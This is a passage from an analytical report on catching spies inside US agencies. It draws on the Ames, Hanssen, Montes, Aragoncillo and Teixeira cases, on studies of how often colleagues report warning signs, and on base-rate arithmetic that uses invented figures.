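The second step involved a good deal of guesswork. The FBI members mostly looked at access, while the CIA members, who knew many of the people, looked for problem officers or those with "just some kind of vibes about them". Ames was on everyone's list, but some members suspected other people more.

The comparison in August 1992 was much stronger evidence. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Ames had made large cash deposits in 1985 and 1986, usually on the next business day after meeting Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. A rich wife could explain the money, but hardly the timing of the deposits. In October the unit traced most of the wire transfers into his accounts to a bank in Zurich. After the FBI took over in 1993, its agents found a torn note in his rubbish about a secret meeting,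 and instructions on his home computer for contacting the KGB.

Behaviour did help identify Ames. He was the only one of the 29 whose finances the unit investigated, because only he had unexplained wealth on record, which the colleague had reported in 1989. But the colleague reported it partly because of the lost agents, and without those losses the unit would have had no list to put him on.

### Which signs would have singled him out

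Ames's drinking would not have singled him out as a spy. After his arrest, he said that there were "many much more serious problems of alcohol abuse" in the directorate and that alcohol was "not a particularly useful signal" in his case. He had an interest in playing down his drinking, and one of his supervisors reportedly called him "one of the worst drunks in the outfit". But he was probably right that such problems were common, since the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also wrote that alcohol abuse seemed widespread at the CIA. Debt was no better a sign, and Ames had paid his off by the time anyone was looking for a spy.

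Investigators on a related case had already found that personal failings were little help in picking out a spy. In 1988, one of them reviewed 90 employees of another CIA office, came up with ten suspects, and complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

The Justice Department's inspector general found that only about 40 CIA employees had access to all the lost cases, and that the agencies could have worked this out years earlier. Checking those 40 for unreported meetings with Soviets or sudden wealth would have brought Ames under suspicion.

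Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that one innocent employee in five drinks heavily and one in five has serious debts, and that the two are unrelated. About 14 of the other 39 people on the list would then show at least one of these signs. Now suppose that one in 20 has unexplained wealth and one in 20 has failed to report meetings with Soviets. The chance that any of the 39 shows both is only about 10%. Among 10,000 employees, though, about 25 innocent people would show both.

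Wealth and access alone would not have singled out Ames, because the officer with the inheritance had also spent too much and known about some of the lost cases. Ames stood out because the dates of his deposits matched the dates of his meetings. The FBI's Washington field office had records of the meetings, and the banks had records of the deposits. The inspector general thought that a joint investigation in 1987 or 1988 could have connected them. That would have been too late to save most of the agents Ames named in June 1985, but it might have ended his spying five or six years sooner.

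## Robert Hanssen: few personal signs, and records nobody checked

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, with long breaks, from November 1979 until his arrest on 18 February 2001. Like Ames, he betrayed Soviet officials who were secretly helping the United States, and he contributed to at least three executions. His colleagues saw a strict Catholic with a large family, not the drinking and sudden wealth that Ames's colleagues could see. The best evidence against him was in bank and computer records that nobody checked.

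The fullest public account is *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the unclassified summary of a secret report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The office's investigators interviewed more than 200 people, including Hanssen. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, led by former FBI and CIA director William Webster, also spoke to him four times for *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002).

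| Period | Who paid him | Known payments | Why he stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | GRU (Soviet military intelligence) | At least $21,000 | His wife caught him reading a GRU message |
| 1985–1991 | KGB | At least $500,000 and three diamonds | Guilt, by his account; the inspector general was sceptical |
| 1999–2001 | The KGB's successor | $50,000, plus $50,000 that the FBI found first | Arrest |

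Hanssen volunteered each time and never gave the Russians his real name, so a defector who had seen his file could have described a spy in American intelligence but not named him.

### What colleagues saw

Hanssen had six children, went to Mass every day and belonged to Opus Dei, a conservative Catholic organisation. He was openly anti-Communist. He had no problem with drink, drugs or gambling, and he did not spend conspicuously. His life seemed to his colleagues to be the opposite of a spy's.

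Hanssen's colleagues found him odd. One supervisor called him the "strangest person" he had worked with at the FBI, and subordinates thought him distant and arrogant. When he headed a unit in the early 1990s, he would sit in his office for hours listening to foreign-language tapes. But many loyal employees are also cold, conceited or bored with their jobs.

Grievance doesn't explain much either. Hanssen's career stalled only in the 1990s, after he had spied in two separate periods. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that traits he had before joining the FBI, such as low self-esteem and a fascination with espionage, probably mattered more than anything that happened to him at work. He had loved James Bond since his youth, collected spy equipment and opened a Swiss bank account. The FBI's checks before hiring him did not reveal these traits, and a taste for spy films would not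 help to identify a future spy among FBI applicants.

Hanssen spent the KGB's money on things his colleagues could not see or had no reason to question. Some of it paid for an extension to his house and private schools for his children. He also gave a stripper, Priscilla Galey, jewels, an American Express card, a Mercedes and a trip to Hong Kong, where he was inspecting an FBI office. According to Time, he registered the Mercedes in her name but at his own home address, so a search of a commercial vehicle database could have turned it up.

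His wife, Bonnie, knew far more than his colleagues did. When she caught him in 1981, he played down what he had done. He later said he had confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs reports that he also told a lawyer. The FBI learned about this first period of spying only after his arrest.

### Breaches that never reached his file

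Hanssen was careless with secrets throughout his career, and many people knew it.

| When | What Hanssen did | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Mishandled classified information in front of his squad | Subordinates | Did not tell his superiors |
| About 1987 | Gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning | Colleagues and a supervisor | Colleagues tried informally to limit his access; nobody recorded the breach |
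| Early 1990s | Broke into colleagues' computers and read Soviet counterintelligence files | Managers, because he told them | Accepted that he was exposing a security flaw |
| Early 1990s | Told British intelligence about an investigation, against a management decision | Managers | Thought less of him for promotion, but put nothing in his file |
| 1995–2001 | Tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer | Computer specialists and the security programme manager | Accepted that he needed it to connect a colour printer |

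The break-in shows how insiders can make a warning sign count in their favor. Hanssen grew nervous about what he had done and reported it himself, claiming it was a demonstration of weak security. The story was believable because he was good with computers and the weakness was real. An honest expert might have run the same test, but probably with permission.

The episode came up again in 1997, when FBI staff asked Earl Pitts, an agent who had pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow, whether he knew of other spies. Pitts said he knew of none for certain but had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The FBI did not pursue this because it already knew about the hacking. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* gives a stronger version, in which Pitts said investigators might want to look at Hanssen. In either version, a convicted spy had connected Hanssen's name with espionage, which should have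 led the FBI to see the hacking differently.

The inspector general thought the breaches showed that Hanssen was unfit to handle secrets, though not necessarily that he was a spy or likely to become one. The FBI could have taken away his access on those grounds alone, without accusing him of treason.

### His searches and his bank account

From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison officer at a State Department office that deals with foreign embassies. The work took a few hours a day. Nobody supervised him, and he received no performance review in six years. But his computer was connected to the FBI's Automated Case Support system, which held thousands of classified documents he had no need to read.

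Hanssen made thousands of improper searches in the FBI's computer system. Many were for secrets to sell, but he also searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he and the Russians left packages for each other, to check whether anyone was investigating him. The system logged searches, but the FBI reviewed the log only when someone had already made an allegation.

An employee's searches for his own name are unusually easy to monitor, because a computer only has to compare the search terms with the user's personal details. It does not need to work out what is normal for each user. Some alarms would be false, since an honest agent might look himself up out of curiosity or to find his old cases. Repeatedly searching for his home address too would be harder to explain.

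Hanssen also hid the money poorly. He kept cash at home in a gym bag, which sometimes held $100,000. In the late 1980s he put large amounts of KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. To explain his spending, he invented stories about family wealth and successful investments. The story about family wealth became partly true in the mid-1990s, when his mother gave him more than $94,000.

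### The brother-in-law's report

Mark Wauck, the brother of Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, was an FBI agent in Chicago. In August 1990 he heard that Bonnie had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in her husband's dresser drawer. He told a supervisor about this and other incidents he found suspicious.

The supervisor dismissed Wauck's concerns. The two men later gave very different accounts of the conversation, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. No rule required the supervisor to pass on such a report, and the FBI had no central office to receive it.

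Cash in a drawer is weak evidence by itself, because people keep cash for many lawful reasons. Wauck's report deserved more attention because it came from a trained agent inside the family and concerned a man with access to the FBI's most important Soviet secrets. It also came in the middle of Hanssen's most active period, when an investigator who checked his bank records could have found deposits far larger than $5,000. Hanssen spied for another 16 months before his second break.

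### One review in 25 years

The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background once, in 1996, 20 years after hiring him. The investigators mainly interviewed people whose names he had supplied, and they did not interview him. They did not have his personnel file, security file or credit reports, though the security file contained nothing about his breaches. Their work still raised questions about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, which nobody resolved.

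Even a thorough review might have found less in 1996 than at other times, because Hanssen had not taken money from Moscow for more than four years. Investigators would have needed to check old bank deposits as well as his current accounts.

Hanssen never took a polygraph test at the FBI. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the National Security Division proposed random tests, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared that innocent agents would fail. That fear was reasonable, and Ames had passed a polygraph while spying.

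The FBI also never asked Hanssen for a detailed financial disclosure form. This was harder to defend, because a presidential order required such disclosures from agents who worked with the most sensitive secrets, according to Fox News' *FBI Fails to Require Money Disclosures by Agents*.

### What Hanssen said would have stopped him

Hanssen told his questioners that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He said meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. He told the Webster commission that only a complete investigation of his finances and bank deposits could have uncovered him.

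These statements may be unreliable. Hanssen was cooperating under a plea agreement, which gave him a reason to be truthful about what he had sold, but nobody could check what he would have done under stricter FBI security. Blaming weak security also suited him. He called his own conduct criminal, then accused the FBI of "criminal negligence" over its case system.

The inspector general doubted Hanssen on other points. Hanssen said he stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for a spy. In July 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and tried to hand over a package. Hanssen denied needing money, although he asked his mother for $10,000 that same day. He also claimed not to remember that his father had died the day before.

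Hanssen's behaviour partly supports the claim about deterrence. He stopped in 1981 when his wife caught him, and again in 1991 when the danger increased. At other times, risk did not stop him. The officer in the garage refused the package, and the Russians' protest to the US government led the FBI to open an investigation that might have identified him. In November 2000 Hanssen wrote to the Russians that he could now face the death penalty for helping them. The next year he suspected that someone had put a tracking device in his car, but he went to his last drop anyway.

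Hanssen's use of a bank next to his office suggests that he felt safe. It is much less certain that a form would have stopped him, because he was a qualified accountant and might have left the account off. A review of his computer searches could also have caught him, contrary to his claim that only a financial investigation could have. He also can't speak for spies who take no money.

### The pursuit of Brian Kelley

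The FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA counterintelligence officer, for Hanssen's crimes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General does not name Kelley, but CBS News interviewed him, his lawyer and David Szady, the FBI official in charge of the investigation.

Investigators suspected Kelley partly because he had helped build the case against Felix Bloch, a State Department official under investigation for spying. The case collapsed after someone warned the Soviets. Kelley said only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and investigators eliminated all of them except him. He also seemed to know about several other cases that the Soviets had learned of. The inspector general thought choosing him as the lead suspect was understandable at first.

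The trouble came when the FBI tested its theory. The investigators searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and set traps, but whatever he did seemed to make him look guilty:

- **The polygraph.** The FBI invented an investigation that required Kelley to take a polygraph test, and he passed. According to his lawyer, the investigators concluded that he was a perfect spy who could beat the machine.
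- **The false Russian.** An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer came to Kelley's door and offered him a passport and an escape. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. By his lawyer's account, the investigators decided that he had seen through the trick.
- **The map.** The searchers found a hand-drawn map of a park near Kelley's home where the FBI had seen Russian agents. They took the markings for places where he left documents. They were his jogging routes. Hanssen lived even closer to the park.

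A test is useful only if some result would count in the suspect's favour. In an example with invented figures, the investigators begin 90% sure of Kelley's guilt, or odds of 9 to 1. Half of guilty officers and 90% of innocent ones would pass the polygraph, while 30% of guilty officers and 95% of innocent ones would report the false Russian. If the two results are independent, the odds fall to 9 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) × (0.3 ÷ 0.95), or about 1.6 to 1, and the investigators should be only about 61% sure. A spy calm enough to pass one test might be more likely to pass the other. Still, after these results, some of the investigators should have looked for another suspect.

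In February 1999 FBI agents asked Kathleen Hunt, a former CIA colleague of Kelley's, whether he talked about diamonds, went to strip clubs or looked at internet pornography. All three clues fitted Hanssen. Hunt found the questions outrageous, but her answers apparently did not make the investigators reconsider.

That spring Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's case system and learned Kelley's name within a day. He later said he returned to espionage partly to "save" the suspect by warning the Russians. He was also badly in debt.

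In August 1999 the investigators confronted Kelley at CIA headquarters. His lawyer said they told his sisters, daughters and friends that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him on full pay for about 18 months, and he learned he might face a charge carrying the death penalty, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011).

About eight of the 25 or so investigators believed Kelley, CBS News reported. Several senior FBI managers also had serious doubts, but they tended to defer to the squad working on the case, which believed it had found him through an objective, scientific process. The CIA's investigators were not equal partners and could not act as a check. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a spy and mentioned none of these doubts. It also left out setbacks and weak points in the evidence,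 so the department's lawyers could not judge the case properly. Some managers who let the report go out expected the lawyers to reject it.

Nobody opened even a preliminary inquiry into an FBI employee during this search. Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, argued in February 1999 that the FBI should look for a spy among its own staff. He said he was told that the authorities were 99.9% sure there was none.

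Szady defended the investigation by saying that the leads had pointed to the CIA. He also asked whether anyone would identify a spy from a hacked computer or a $75,000 home improvement. He was right that neither would mean much in an ordinary workforce. As with Ames, they would have meant more within a short list of people who knew about the betrayed cases, but the FBI could not draw up such a list for its own staff. An FBI task force had tried in 1986 and 1987, after the arrest of two important Soviet sources, but found the records too poor to show who had known about the sources. It still reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

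Evidence from Moscow cleared Kelley. The FBI offered large payments there for information it hoped would convict him, and in 2000 it obtained a Russian intelligence file with a recording of the spy's voice. The voice was not Kelley's, and some investigators suggested he had used a go-between, until someone from the FBI recognised it as Hanssen's. The FBI later exonerated Kelley, and he returned to the CIA, where he taught other officers about the mistakes in the case. He died in 2011. Earley, who wrote about the wake, says Kelley forgave his accusers.

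### What the FBI had changed by 2007

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003. Its follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found that the FBI had made significant progress on most of them but had not finished some of the most important.

| Area | In Hanssen's time | By September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disclosure | No detailed form | About 10,000 employees had to file in 2006; 19,000 planned by 2008 |
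| Polygraph tests | None required of serving staff | 18,384 people subject to testing by 2005, including some from outside the FBI |
| Search for spies in the FBI | Temporary teams | Permanent unit since 2002, only recently freed from other duties |
| Security breaches | Often unrecorded | Central reporting programme since 2003 |
| Central collection of concerns about employees | None | Still none |
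| Paper documents leaving the building | Little control | Still a weakness |

Under new government-wide standards, the FBI had stopped interviewing references and neighbours in background reviews unless something else raised a concern. It was still using the case system that Hanssen had exploited, because it had abandoned the planned replacement in 2005. Monitoring had improved, but a single instructor was responsible for training staff to use the system. An FBI spokesman said the bureau would carry out the remaining measures but gave no timetable, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

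A new case had already tested the reforms. Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine who had worked in the Vice President's office, joined the FBI as an analyst in July 2004. He soon began taking documents about the Philippines from the case system and passing them to current and former officials there.

On 5 November 2004 a colleague noticed the search terms "Philippines" and "corruption" on Aragoncillo's screen, although his group worked on terrorism. She told the security officer the same day, explaining that people had become more careful since Hanssen. The officer thought a guilty person would not search so openly on a screen that faced the room, so he doubted there was a problem. He walked past the desk a couple of times, saw nothing unusual, and never considered checking the search log.

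In March 2005 immigration officials asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was involving himself in the case of a former Philippine police official. The FBI's Security Division passed this on as possible ordinary misconduct, and the security officer took three months to connect it with the earlier report. When the FBI checked the logs in July, it found that Aragoncillo had regularly searched for his own name and had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his job.

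The newer checks at hiring had not stopped Aragoncillo either. In April 2004 he passed a polygraph that included a question about disclosing classified information, although he had already handed over secrets from the Vice President's office. His credit report showed heavy debts and a large recent repayment, which the FBI did not investigate. The repayment may have been innocent, since the DOJ Office of the Inspector General knew of no evidence that he had received much money for the documents. He said he had acted out of loyalty to the country where he was born.

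## Who notices, who reports, and how spies are caught

A colleague reported Leandro Aragoncillo the day she saw his screen, but the FBI took eight months to check his searches. There is more public data on how often people notice and report warning signs than on what happens after a report.

### What the 83 cases show

Jaros and colleagues found that someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in 32 of their 83 cases (39%). In 23 of those 32 (72%), someone reported it. The researchers found no evidence of a report in the other nine.

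Another 33 people showed at least one of the other behaviours or life events the study coded, such as talking about the theft or suffering a career setback that contributed to it, but there is no record that anyone was concerned. Some of these signs would have been very hard to see. Fifteen people planned the theft (e.g. by scouting places to leave packages), and 16 prepared for a possible arrest (e.g. by getting a foreign passport).

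The 39% figure is probably too low, because newspapers and court files rarely mention colleagues who had a vague suspicion and kept it to themselves. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, the official commission set up after John Walker's arrest found in 1985 that in virtually every recent espionage case, a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have affected the person's access. But the commission gave no count, and almost any conduct can seem relevant once people know that someone was a spy.

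The 72% figure probably overstates how often people report what they notice, because the study includes only spies who were caught, and a report makes a spy more likely to be caught. Suppose people notice something odd about 100 spies and report 40 of them. If the authorities catch 80% of those reported and 20% of the rest, they catch 32 reported spies and 12 unreported ones. A researcher studying these 44 cases would find a report in 73% of them, although the true rate was 40%.

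The count also doesn't show who noticed, who received the report or whether it led to the arrest. The "someone" could be a wife or a friend. A report that a supervisor dismissed, as in Robert Hanssen's case, would count the same as the one that exposed Jonathan Pollard.

### Why few people report

Wood and Marshall-Mies asked people in classified workplaces what they did about colleagues who worried them. Between December 2000 and September 2002, they reviewed the rules and earlier research, interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. They asked about everything the Adjudicative Guidelines cover, not just spying.

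The managers and the focus groups agreed that people make very few reports. The managers estimated that most reports come from employees reporting themselves, a few from supervisors, and even fewer from colleagues. They had to estimate because the Defense Department did not track who made each report.

Wood and Marshall-Mies cite two earlier counts with similar results. Fischer and Morgan examined 864 cases from fiscal year 1998 in which people lost their clearances. Supervisors supplied 13% of the damaging information about military personnel and 4% to 5% of that about civilians and contractors. Colleagues supplied at most about 1%. Kramer and colleagues reviewed 4,721 reinvestigation files at four agencies to see which interviews had produced relevant information.

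| Person interviewed | Defense Department | Office of Personnel Management | CIA | National Reconnaissance Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Colleague | 1% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Neighbour | Under 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Former spouse | 16% | 24% | 29% | 29% |

Wood and Marshall-Mies think supervisors and colleagues know more than these percentages suggest. They are probably right, but the low figures don't prove that people are withholding information, since there is presumably nothing serious to report about most people with clearances. The figures for former spouses are also hard to interpret, because investigators interviewed them in only a very small share of cases, perhaps those where there was already some trouble, and a former spouse may have a grudge. Still, a former spouse has seen bank statements and unexplained trips that colleagues usually haven't.

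People in the study gave several reasons for keeping quiet. They feared harming the colleague or facing repercussions themselves, and the department's regulation did not guarantee that their names would stay confidential. Many disliked informing on a teammate. "Big Brother is not the American way," one manager said. Earlier research had found that supervisors also worried about readiness and about how a subordinate's problem would reflect on their leadership.

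The regulation added to the confusion by telling employees to report "information with potentially serious security significance", a phrase they did not understand. They could see why a stolen document mattered, but not why a colleague's drinking did. A supervisor said of personal matters, "You don't want to play God", and explained that people gave a colleague the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure.

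The same supervisor insisted that everyone in the room would report a real threat. A survey of the public gives this some support. Four-fifths said they would report a colleague who broke security rules, but half of those would first ask the colleague to stop. Asking first is considerate if the colleague is only careless, but it would warn a spy. People also don't always do what they say they would in surveys. Jerry Whitworth's colleagues saw him break clear rules and explained it charitably.

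Speaking up about a colleague's personal troubles may also help. Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, said from prison that if somebody had told a supervisor he was not coping, it would have stopped him, at least for a while. He may be wrong, and this is a convenient belief for a convicted spy. Wood and Marshall-Mies took the point seriously and suggested that supervisors send troubled employees to counselling while security officers deal with serious breaches.

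### A shorter list

Their main proposal was a short list, with examples, of behaviour that everyone must report. It would leave out drinking, debt and other personal troubles. PERSEREC published such a list in 2005 as *Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials*, or CORE. *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, by Wood, Crawford and Lang, sets out the research behind it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still offers the list to industry and universities on its *Personnel Security* page, which describes the listed behaviours as serious and requiring "little or no speculation".

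The idea is sound because people are poor judges of ambiguous behaviour. HSToday, a homeland security news site, points out that observers make more mistakes when the facts are unclear or second-hand, usually without realising it. A colleague who walks out of an office with a document is harder to judge than a stranger who does the same, because the colleague belongs there.

Not all official lists have met this standard. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Reporting the Threat* includes clear breaches, such as copying classified material without permission, storing it at home and removing its classification markings, but it also includes volunteering for duties beyond the normal job in order to gain access. A colleague can see someone volunteer but has to guess why, and ambitious analysts also volunteer for extra duties.

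A short list confined to clear breaches would have covered Whitworth's copying and Pollard's package, but it would leave out a new Jaguar or a feeling that something about a colleague is wrong. Colleagues reported these kinds of things about Aldrich Ames and, as described below, Ana Montes. It seems best to require reports of clear breaches and make reports of everything else optional.

PERSEREC returned to the subject in *Enhancing Supervisor Reporting of Behaviors of Concern* (2019), drawing on a literature review and expert interviews. The experts wanted clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also said that supervisors who failed to report faced too few consequences. The researchers also examined British forms that supervisors use to assess their staff. They thought the forms were not suited to assessing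 every clearance holder but were an excellent model for people in high-risk positions.

Much of this repeats what people said in 2003, which suggests that the problem persisted. The call for more accountability is new, and it might backfire if supervisors report everything to protect themselves.

MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* describes guides for supervisors, each covering one type of job. To write a guide, behavioural scientists interview at least 20 people who do the job, and their supervisors, and then describe what such employees have access to, what puts them under stress and what behaviour should cause concern. This could help a supervisor tell odd behaviour from ordinary behaviour in that job, since a systems administrator and a translator, for example, have different reasons for working at midnight.

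### Events that commanders already knew about

Reports also go missing when nobody has to inform on a friend, so reluctance to do so cannot be the whole explanation. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) checked whether serious events recorded in other Defense Department databases had matching reports in the security clearance system. Most of the events dated from 2014 to 2017, and nearly all the people involved were military. The table gives the most generous count for each type of event, allowing six months for a matching report, or up to two years for the criminal investigations.

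| Event on record | Events checked | With a matching security report |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 19% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 6% |
| Protection order | 182 | 10% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 19% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 20% |

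(Dickerhoof and colleagues print 14.3% for warrants and protection orders too, but their own counts of 7 in 118 and 19 in 182 give the lower figures here.)

The drug tests are the most telling evidence because nobody had to notice a problem or inform on a friend. The laboratory sends every positive result to the person's command, and commanders have a duty to report it, yet more than 90% of positive results had no matching report. Dickerhoof and colleagues suspect that commanders wait for definitive proof, or for a decision to discharge the person, before they involve the security system.

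The study shows that requiring a report does not ensure that one is filed, but it does not show that the department missed any spies. Failing a drug test is very different from spying, and the researchers could not tell whether commanders had dealt with the matter themselves or whether the missing reports did any harm. Some of those reports may also exist under a different heading or a later date. The study's most practical recommendation is to explore copying such events into the security system automatically, which would work for arrests and drug tests but not for a colleague's suspicion.

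### Ana Montes: a report in a drawer

Ana Montes spied for Cuba while working for the Defense Intelligence Agency. She received coded instructions by short-wave radio and gave her handler information on encrypted disks. According to Intel Today's *The Queen of Cuba* (2017), security officials knew about her views on foreign policy and worried about her access to sensitive information, but they had no reason to think she was passing it on. She had also passed a polygraph.

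In 1996 one of her colleagues had a hunch that Cuba's intelligence service was influencing her, and took it to a DIA security official. The official questioned Montes, got no admission from her and kept a record of the interview. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and contacted the bureau about Montes. The FBI reviewed the facts and opened an investigation.

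The colleague had the same suspicion in 1996 and in 2000, but it was much more useful the second time. Suppose this kind of suspicion is 20 times as likely to arise about a spy as about an innocent employee. In an agency with one spy among 10,000 people, the chance that the suspect is the spy is about one in 500. If the FBI knows a spy exists and can narrow the search to 100 people, the chance rises to about one in six. These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense to keep a weak report where somebody can find it again.

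In this case, the FBI learned about the interview because one official remembered it. If he had retired in 1999, the FBI might never have heard about it. A central file of such reports, which the FBI still lacked in 2007, would have been safer, but it would also have held the names of many innocent people.

CNN (2016) reported that the FBI was later able to decipher the messages Montes was sending to her handlers. The FBI had hoped to catch the handlers too, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA chose Montes for a team that would analyse bombed targets in Afghanistan, which would have given her access to war plans. The FBI arrested her on 21 September, and she pleaded guilty to conspiracy. A Defense Department counterintelligence official said afterwards, "The only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

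### Jack Teixeira: warnings that stayed in the unit

Jack Teixeira was a leaker, and no foreign service recruited him. He was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. The job gave him access to Top Secret networks but no reason to read the intelligence on them. He shared secret material, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with other users of the online chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

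His supervisors had been writing memos about him for seven months, but he kept his access throughout. Prosecutors later filed three of the memos in court. In September 2022 a supervisor saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. In October he asked such specific questions at a briefing that his superiors suspected he was still reading intelligence reports and ordered him to stop. At the end of January 2023 another sergeant saw him looking at intelligence that had nothing to do with his job.

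The Air Force inspector general published a review that December. It found that members of the unit had failed to take proper action after learning of his "intelligence-seeking activities" (Stars and Stripes, 2023), but found no evidence that his chain of supervisors knew he was disclosing anything. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost their commands (WBUR, 2023). The inspector general believed that several officials had intentionally failed to act as the rules required (WBUR, 2023). According to the review, some of them held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact.

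Teixeira's case weakens the idea that people will report clear breaches as long as the rules are clear. His supervisors saw him seek out secret material he did not need, recognised that this was wrong, and wrote it down. This was a clearer breach than a divorce or a drinking problem, yet they treated it as a matter of unit discipline, much as Pollard's supervisor had treated him as a bad employee.

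After the second warning, the unit could have cut off his access to intelligence he had no need to read. Supervisors will report less if they expect an overreaction, so a mild and predictable first response may matter more than another list of warning signs.

### What finally points to a spy

Colleagues' reports are only one of the ways spies are discovered. The table shows what happened in some of the best-known cases.

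| Person | Earlier concern on record | What led investigators to the person | From first concern to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drummond | None known | Soviet officer informing for the FBI | – |
| Chin | None known | Chinese defector | – |
| Allen | Colleagues' reports | The same reports | Not known |
| Ames | Colleague's report, 1989 | Lost agents, then bank deposits | 4 years 3 months |
| Hanssen | Brother-in-law's report, 1990 | Russian intelligence file | 10 years 6 months |
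| Montes | Colleague's report, 1996 | FBI search for a Cuban agent, then the old report | About 5 years |
| Aragoncillo | Colleague's report, 2004 | Immigration officials' query, then search logs | 10 months |
| Teixeira | Supervisor's memo, 2022 | Leaked documents online | 7 months |

These cases are famous partly because the authorities handled several of them badly, so they are not a fair sample. No good breakdown of all known cases exists, partly because agencies keep their methods secret. Still, the eight cases in the table suggest that colleagues' reports tend to become useful once outside information arrives. In five of them, somebody had already raised a concern, but nobody treated it as urgent until then.

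**Defectors and sources** are the most direct route, because someone inside the foreign service may know the spy's name or enough to identify them. Employers can't control when such a source appears. It can happen in the first year of the spying or, as in Larry Wu-tai Chin's case, after about thirty years.

Sometimes the first clue is that a foreign power knows something it shouldn't. US officials call this an anomaly, and since 1996 a National Security Council memorandum has required agencies to report anomalies to counterintelligence. In 1981 the US Navy found that the Soviet Union had removed a secret American tap from an undersea cable. The removal suggested a leak but didn't reveal its source. The FBI didn't find the source until 1985, when a Soviet defector's information led it to Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee.

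**Undercover agents** dealt with 28 of the 83 people (34%) in the 2019 study. Stings may not have exposed all of them, because the FBI also uses stings to gather evidence against people it already suspects, as when it sent someone posing as a Russian to Brian Kelley's door. Herbig and Wiskoff's older data offer a better clue to how often stings expose spies. The authorities caught 39 of the 150 people in that data (26%) before they could pass anything on, often in a sting.

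Nathan Laatsch, a recent example, was a computer specialist at the DIA who worked with its insider threat division, so he presumably knew the warning signs well. According to the charges that federal prosecutors announced in May 2025, the inquiry began that March with a tip that someone had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government, rather than with anything his colleagues had noticed. An FBI agent then posed as an official of that government. Prosecutors alleged that Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk and left them on a thumb drive in a park.

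**Spouses** can know more than any colleague. John Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI in November 1984, but the local office filed her account without acting on it. Other agents took it up some months later, and the FBI arrested him in May 1985. Bonnie Hanssen caught her husband in 1981 but did not report him. A wife who reports her husband may lose her marriage, home and income.

**Audits** of computer records or bank accounts seldom provide the first lead in these cases. They mostly help investigators who already have a name or a short list. After the documents appeared online, for example, the FBI identified Teixeira through another Discord user and Discord's billing records. Government logs then showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents. Those logs already existed when his supervisors were writing their memos, and checking them then might have shown how much he was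 reading.

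## How many innocent people the signs would flag

Jack Teixeira's supervisors already had his name, so checking his logs would have been a small job. A security office that has only a list of warning signs must consider everyone who shows them. There is a simple argument that this cannot work:

1. Spies are very rare.
2. Innocent employees often show the same signs.
3. Most of the people whom a sign flags are therefore innocent.
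4. So the signs cannot pick out spies.

The public record supports the first premise well. About 5.4 million people belonged to the US "national security population" in October 2022, according to government figures cited in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a jobs site for people with clearances. If all 67 people in Herbig's latest group had been active at once, and nine more had escaped notice for each of them, there would have been 670 spies, or about one in 8,000 people. An organisation that foreign services target heavily could have a higher rate, but spies would still be rare.

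There is less evidence for the second premise. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, states that many people show the common warning signs and most of them never spy. This is surely true, but the article gives no rates. The example below shows that the argument holds even if the signs are not very common.

### One sign, then two, then three

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm has 5,000 employees, and two of them are spies. Half of all spies show a certain sign, and so do 5% of innocent employees. On average, the sign will flag one of the two spies and about 250 of the 4,998 innocent employees. Of the roughly 251 people flagged, one, or 0.4%, is a spy.

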